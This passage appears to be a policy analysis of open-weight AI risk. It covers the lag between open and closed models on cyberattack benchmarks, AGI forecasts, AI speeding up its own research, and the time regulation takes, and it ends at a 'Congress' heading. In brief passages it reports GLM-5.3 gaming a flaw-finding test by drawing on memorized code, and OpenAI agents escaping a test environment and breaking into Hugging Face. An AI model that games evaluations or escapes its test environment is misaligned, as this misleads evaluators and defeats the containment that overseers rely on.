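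Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open-weight rivals look dangerous, so its claim should not be accepted on its word alone. CAISI's independent estimate of a four-month lag supports the claim, since four months before GLM-5.3's release in August is April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is less favourable. Counting back from August gives January or February, which would make GLM-5.3 comparable to the models just before Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, instead counted back from October, which gives March or April.

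The security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 some way behind the newest closed models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate and slightly different assessment. On this evidence, open-weight models had roughly reached Mythos Preview's level on some tests by the end of August but were still below it on others. The projection was about as accurate as a four-month range could be expected to be.

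GLM-5.3 also weakens the protection that comes from models being too large for most people to run. CAISI considers it better at cyberattacks than K3, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it has only 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3. Compressed to the same degree as K3, it would take up about 160 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary computer, but a small company could run it. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier models from a year earlier or less, so controlling models through the companies that host them may work for only months.

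### Projections from September 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This ability is much more serious than finishing The Last Ones and plausibly meets the standard of a billion dollars of damage. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, an equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. Using the shortest general lag in the table and the longest cyber lag that AISI measured in 2025 widens the range to December 2026 through July 2027.

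This projection is less certain than the one for Mythos Preview. "Critical" is OpenAI's own classification, and no outside body applies a matching threshold to open-weight models. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April. GLM-5.3 has since repeated much of that progress, but it is a single case, and Astra may be a larger jump.

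It is unclear when AI models first became dangerously capable of helping to make biological and chemical weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches its threshold for helping to make known kinds of these weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. An earlier model may have already reached the lower threshold, since Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out a similar level of risk. If the cyber lag applied to biology, an open-weight model would match Opus 5.5 between January and April 2027. If an earlier model had already reached the threshold, an open-weight model might reach it sooner.

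There is no good reason to assume that the cyber lag also applies to biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, in more detail, than US models did. But CAISI was testing the model's safeguards and did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that readily gave wrong instructions would score high on this measure, even though it would be a poor guide to making a weapon. The biological lag could be shorter or longer than the cyber lag, and regulators need it measured before they can plan around it.

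### What could change the lag

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and US export controls restrict their access to the most advanced chips. If closed developers keep increasing the computing power they use for training and their open-weight rivals cannot, the lag between closed and open-weight models should grow. It has not clearly grown so far. The lag AISI reported for cyberattacks shortened between 2025 and 2026, and its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on external data, also described a gap that had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months.

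One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can pass on abilities for much less than they cost to create. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two closed US models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They did not prove it, and Z.AI did not respond to Axios.

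Distillation may pass on some abilities better than others, which The Decoder raised as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at writing exploits. Closed models refuse such requests, so a developer who trains on their answers plausibly gets few examples of exploits. If so, safeguards on closed models slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones. The effect seems limited, though, because a developer can train for those skills directly, as Axios reported Z.AI had done with GLM-5.3.

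The lag would no longer be a useful guide if developers stopped publishing their best models. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limits on sending weights abroad. Z.AI, a leading open-weight developer, held a model back for two weeks because of its cyber capabilities, then released the weights under a permissive licence. But a single company that kept publishing at the frontier of open-weight models would keep the lag short, so a policy change at one or two developers would have little effect on it.

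A constant lag also becomes more serious as the frontier speeds up. AISI measures progress by the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. At the newer rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. The faster rate also means that each new generation of open-weight models gains more than the last one did in the same number of months, so a regulator who tested one generation and found it harmless would learn less about the next.

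### From test results to real harm

An open-weight model can match a closed model on a benchmark and still be unable to cause a disaster. The Last Ones has no security staff watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attacker to find. K3 completed it, and AISI and CAISI conclude from this that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Such an attack could ruin a small business, but an attacker would have to repeat it against a great many targets to come close to a billion dollars of damage.

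Repeated attempts are cheap, however. AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed Claude models. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $460, so a criminal might accept a success rate of one in ten, although failed attempts on a real network may alert its owner.

Test results can also overstate what a model would do against unfamiliar software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code memorized from training. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered program with the original it memorized, but this doesn't work for a flaw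 that was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects capability estimates generally and may not affect the lag between closed and open-weight models.

Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers of open-source browsers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out what the flaw was. The victim would need to click only once. GLM-5.3 did not have to discover the flaws, and nobody used the exploits against real users. The result is still better evidence of danger than a score on a simulated network, because Firefox is software that people depend on.

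Comparisons of raw ability may also understate how much open-weight models help an attacker. CAISI and AISI switched off the system-level safeguards on US models before testing them, to measure what the models could do, but the public gets the versions with safeguards. An attacker blocked by those safeguards would gain more from an open-weight model four months behind the frontier than from a closed model at the frontier.

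The harm also depends on what defenders do during the lag. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, and Fasano and colleagues say these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers cannot exploit the flaws that are repaired before an open-weight model catches up. But developers have to write the repairs and users have to install them, and hospitals and small firms often run old software for years.

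In biology, answering questions is further from causing harm, because someone has to do the laboratory work. AISI found that models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and diagnosing failed experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps novices by randomly assigning 153 of them to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material.

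Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect on completing it.

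The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology questions did not turn novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who could already do the laboratory work and might use a model to solve one difficult problem. The trial is also already dated. If biology followed the pattern of cyberattacks, open-weight models would have caught up with the trial's closed models by about early 2026, and models published in 2027 would be well beyond them. No comparable trial has reported results for the models of 2026.

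## What forecasts of human-level AI say about Hall's "many years"

Hall's fourth premise, that there is time to build oversight, rested on a forecast she gave without a date or definition. In January 2024, most forecasters would have agreed with her. The medians of forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050. Forecasters define human-level AI differently and disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development.

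### What forecasters expected in January 2024

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the largest survey of its kind at the time. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance that this would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continued undisrupted. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060, 13 years later.

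Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, expected AGI to take longer. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, and about a 20% chance by 2050.

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, expected a less capable form of AI much sooner. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which appears to date from 2023, reported a forecast of January 2026 for "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system able to do what a typical college graduate finds easy. The tests included solving school-level maths problems from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

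Hall was speaking of AGI "in any form that mattered", which suggests something well beyond this, so "many years" was an ordinary view in January 2024. But the survey that best supports her also gave a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI by 2027, and its median forecast had moved by 13 years in just one year.

### How the definition changes the date

The latest predicted dates for AGI among the 2026 forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in that job, at no more than five times the human's cost. A system that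 beat almost every programmer and mathematician but made a poor judge or therapist would therefore not count as AGI.

Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, experts put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption and gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. AGI then becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. (This treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's forecast, which is a simplification.)

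The panel was also predicting its own opinion. The question was when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed, and they may not agree until well after it is built. The reaction to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how such a delay could happen. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports the model's results on a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory features OpenAI had designed. OpenAI said the model had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, also disputed the label, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Astra's skill at cyberattacks is equally dangerous whether or not it is AGI.

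The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. The 2023 AI Impacts survey also asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' median answer was 2116, 69 years later than their median for high-level machine intelligence. The two dates should be about the same, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Neither year should therefore be treated as a precise estimate.

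On Metaculus in July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. According to Longterm Wiki, the general system must pass a difficult Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), do well on academic and programming tests, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a detailed model car. An AI that could do every programming job would fail this definition if it couldn't assemble the car. Cyberattacks don't require that kind of robotic skill, so the 2032 date could be years too late for planning against them.

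Some of the most confident forecasts do not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examined the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its October 2026 edition made nine predictions for the following year, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee points out that nobody will be able to say whether it came true. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, which also gave no definition. A regulator cannot learn from either forecast what would exist in 2027 or 2028.

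### Whether AI will speed up its own development

Differences in definition do not explain the widest disagreement between forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The update describes such AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for which the median forecast was 2050.

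The group expects AI to take over the work of improving AI, with each generation of models helping to build the next one sooner. Forecasters who expect this predict a short gap between AI that can do AI research and AI that can do almost everything else, while those who think research will be slowed by the need for experiments and computing power, or by the messiness of real work, predict a gap of decades.

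In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still forecast that an "automated coder" was years away. It defined this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

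They changed their minds because of a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. Its main finding, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers still controlled the work.

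METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not contribute to the report, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

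This is a lot to conclude from one investigation of one company, and outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR collected that figure from informal polls and interviews.

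The extrapolations also differ. Lifland and colleagues' main model, fitted to METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. A simpler projection, based on how much faster staff said they were working, gave mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of fast progress very seriously, still put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

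In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these projections start from the wrong measurements. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so they favour well-defined problems over the vague and unfinished ones people face at work. Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's benchmark trend would predict.

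Naam's analysis uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, and METR studied only Anthropic. Both could be right if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, or if benchmark scores are rising faster than practical usefulness. The second explanation would make a superhuman researcher in 2027 much less likely. Comparable figures from Anthropic on real tasks would help show which explanation is correct.

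| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024, published September 2026 | The same | 2042 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
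| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Most of these forecasts predate METR's report. The AI Impacts figure of 2042 comes from answers researchers gave in December 2024, some time before it was published.

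### How accurate the forecasters have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel to predict the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured just over 3 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

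The forecasting errors in mathematics may be larger still. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites the December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Each of these famous problems carries a $1 million prize. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

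In September 2026, OpenAI said it had solved one of the problems. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed its main technical checks, but the institute that awards the prize has not accepted it. If either solution holds up, AI will have solved or helped solve one of the problems roughly 14 years before a date by which experts gave it only a somewhat better than even chance of doing so.

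Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These results only partly support Hall's view that the companies exaggerate the speed of AI. The companies did err in that direction, but on Todd's scoring their forecasts were more accurate than those of most independent forecasters.

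Experts may not be equally wrong about 2050. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition concerns performance in real occupations, where progress has been harder to see than on benchmarks. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Customers are evidently finding more use for the models than the forecasters expected.

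Other forecasts have been too early. Metaculus users once expected weakly general AI in January 2026, but it had not arrived by then. In a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median forecast was October 2027. According to Metaculus, the median had moved to April 2027 by August 2025 and to August 2028 by July 2026. The expected date therefore moved 16 months later in those last 11 months, even though models were improving quickly. Part of the reason may be that the definition requires a system to explore an old video game, and no company has much to gain from training its best model to do that.

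The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about AI speeding up research. Eleven months later, the group returned its forecasts to 2027 after seeing evidence that AI was speeding up research. It was right to respond to new evidence, but forecasts that changed this much within a year could change again.

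The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours compared forecasts from five groups of experts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. It found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagreed. A regulator therefore has little reason to rely on one group and ignore the rest.

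### Whether "many years" is still defensible

"Many years" is still a reasonable estimate if Hall means AI that can match strong professionals in every office job, since the expert panel's median forecast is more than two decades away. It is easier to defend for the full automation of labour, including physical work. It is hard to defend for the general AI system on Metaculus, which forecasters in July expected in about six years.

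A confident forecast of "many years" is no longer defensible for AI that can take over programming or AI research. In April, before METR's report, the AI Futures Project already expected an automated coder within two to four years. These systems would matter for decisions about release although they fall short of AGI. Anyone with enough computing power who downloaded a superhuman AI researcher could use it to develop stronger models, possibly in a country with no oversight. If open-weight models continued to trail closed ones by several months, a superhuman AI researcher could be downloaded less than a year after the first closed version appeared.

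Even a median decades away does not show that there is enough time to build oversight. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of human-level AI, but Hall's premise requires a low chance that dangerous AI arrives before oversight is ready, which depends on the early part of the forecast. In the 2023 survey, a median of 2047 came with a 10% chance by 2027. Another forecast could have the same median but not reach a 10% chance until 2040, and it would call for very different preparations.

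A group's median also hides how much its members disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose half of a panel expects AGI around 2030 and the other half around 2070. The median might fall near 2050, which nobody on the panel considers likely. Regulators who planned for 2050 would be 20 years late if the first half were right.

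The most alarming forecast can affect a government's plans even if officials doubt it. Suppose they give the AI Futures Project's November forecast a weight of one fifth and otherwise treat AI capable of all white-collar work before 2028 as impossible. They would still put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 7–13%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the AI could do and how soon oversight could be ready.

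## How long laws and oversight bodies take to build

Whether Hall's fourth premise holds depends on both when dangerous AI arrives and build time, the period from the decision to regulate until rules are in force and a staffed body can enforce them. The European Union took more than five years to do this with its AI Act. The US government designed a voluntary testing scheme in two months, and Britain opened a testing institute in about six months. Only the AI Act is binding, but it does not require developers to get permission before publishing weights.

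### Where the time goes

A technical law usually goes through six stages. Officials gather evidence, draft the rule and get it enacted. Experts write technical standards, which turn a vague duty, such as testing a model adequately, into a procedure an engineer can follow and an inspector can check. The government hires and trains staff, who then take the first enforcement action. Some stages can overlap, and a government in a hurry may start enforcing before the standards are finished.

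The US government spent nine months studying open-weight models. President Biden ordered the study in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and it advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This was reasonable advice about the models of 2024, but it would work only if the government kept monitoring and was willing to act on what it found. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI plan that July called for developers to make open-weight models freely available, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025).

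How long a law takes to pass depends mostly on politics. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020, helped by a draft that officials had prepared for a flu pandemic. Without an emergency, most bills fail. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. A realistic estimate of how long oversight takes to build should therefore allow for failed attempts.

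Standards take a long time to write because companies, academics and officials have to agree on them. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

The table shows how long each law or other measure took to get from the first formal proposal or order to the date when a regulator could enforce it. For voluntary measures, it shows the time until they were ready to use.

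| Measure | Start | In force | Enforceable | Time | Covers open-weight releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation | January 2012 | May 2016 | May 2018 | 6 years 4 months | No, only the use of personal data |
| UK Online Safety Act | April 2019 | October 2023 | March 2025 | 5 years 11 months | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | Yes, without prior approval |
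| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months | No, only uses |
| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | No, only public services |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | Never (no legal powers) | 6 months | It can test them but not stop them |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed | Never | – | It would have |
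| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 1 year | Yes, but only disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months | Yes, but mainly disclosure |
| US voluntary testing | June 2026 | August 2026 | Never (voluntary) | 2 months | Reportedly not at first |

The starting dates are not fully comparable. The timeline for the Online Safety Act starts with a policy paper, three years before the government introduced the bill, while the timeline for SB 53 starts with the bill. The state laws would have longer timelines if these included the research and earlier bills behind them.

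### The European Union

The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators added rules for these models while negotiating the Act. The Act came into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

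Five years and three months may overstate how long rules for powerful models take. EU governments first agreed on a text covering general-purpose AI in December 2022, three years and eight months before enforcement began. But they added it to a bill already halfway through the legislature, which a government starting from nothing could not do. Some duties will also take effect later, because developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

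The missing standards affected the two halves of the Act differently. For general-purpose models, independent experts took about ten months to write a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. For high-risk uses, the EU postponed the duties from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, partly because the standards were not ready. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, only eight months after it was proposed, but it mostly extended deadlines.

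The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the law came into force. The Commission sent questions to Apple, Google and Meta the same day, although its guidelines on the ban were still a draft, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A regulator can enforce a ban like this without detailed standards because its scope is fairly clear. Banning the release of models with dangerous capabilities would be harder because someone would first have to decide which test results count as dangerous. Hall told MPs in April 2026 that nobody knew this yet.

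#### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts some open-weight models from some of its rules. Developers qualify if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. They then do not have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

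The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for highly capable general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, including by trying to misuse them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure the models against cyberattacks. It is reasonable to treat these models differently because publishing a model's weights gives outsiders much of the information the waived documents would contain, but does not make a dangerous model safer.

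The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses at a time by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. A developer that trains efficiently can therefore produce a strong model without triggering the presumption. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, but it may learn how capable the model is only after the weights are public.

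#### Enforcement and the moment of release

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those contacted. These requests come before any formal proceedings, so they are a much weaker form of enforcement than a fine. The first large fine under the EU's data protection regulation came eight months after the rules began to apply, when the French regulator fined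 Google €50 million in January 2019.

It is uncertain whether the AI Office can act before a release. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official made an exception for a model that escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Punto Informatico expects even this interpretation to lead to legal disputes.

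If the official is right, the rules may apply to an open-weight model only after people have downloaded it. The developer is supposed to have assessed the risks by then, but no EU regulator has to approve the release. The threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to do the assessment, though that threat is weaker for a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

### The United States

#### The states

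California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, came closest to pre-release oversight. It would have barred developers from releasing the largest models, openly or otherwise, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would have judged this risk themselves, subject to audits and possible lawsuits by the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

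A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires disclosure about catastrophic risks and reports of serious safety incidents. It covers open-weight models but gives no one the power to delay or forbid their release. SB 53 took a year from its introduction, or 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047, and it left out the earlier bill's ban on unsafe releases. Its computing threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is ten times the EU's and about 30 times what DeepSeek needed to train V3.

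The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have forbidden unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's disclosure law. It takes effect in January 2027. In Illinois, SB 315 does not require audits until 2028.

A law can also be weakened before anyone has to obey it. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, then postponed it. In May 2026, with lawsuits pending from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado has spent more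 than two years building its oversight and has dropped the requirements that took longest to prepare for.

#### Voluntary federal testing

The federal government moved much faster, but only by making its scheme voluntary. Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 accelerated the administration's work on AI security, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness. He signed a revised version on 2 June. It cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

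The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a scheme under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. The government would have up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Nothing in the section on this scheme authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models, according to the order. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their 1 August deadline.

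The resulting framework reportedly left out open-weight models. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defined covered models as closed-source, without saying clearly how capable or risky they had to be. It also said that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. But according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the frontier.

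Outsiders could not check whether this had happened, because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models. A company that wanted to cooperate before releasing a model might therefore not have known how.

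Adding open-weight models to Trump's AI framework would help with American developers that volunteer, but it would do little about the Chinese companies behind most of the leading open-weight models. Those companies have no obvious reason to give the US government a month's access to a model before release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the framework was never suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

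#### Congress

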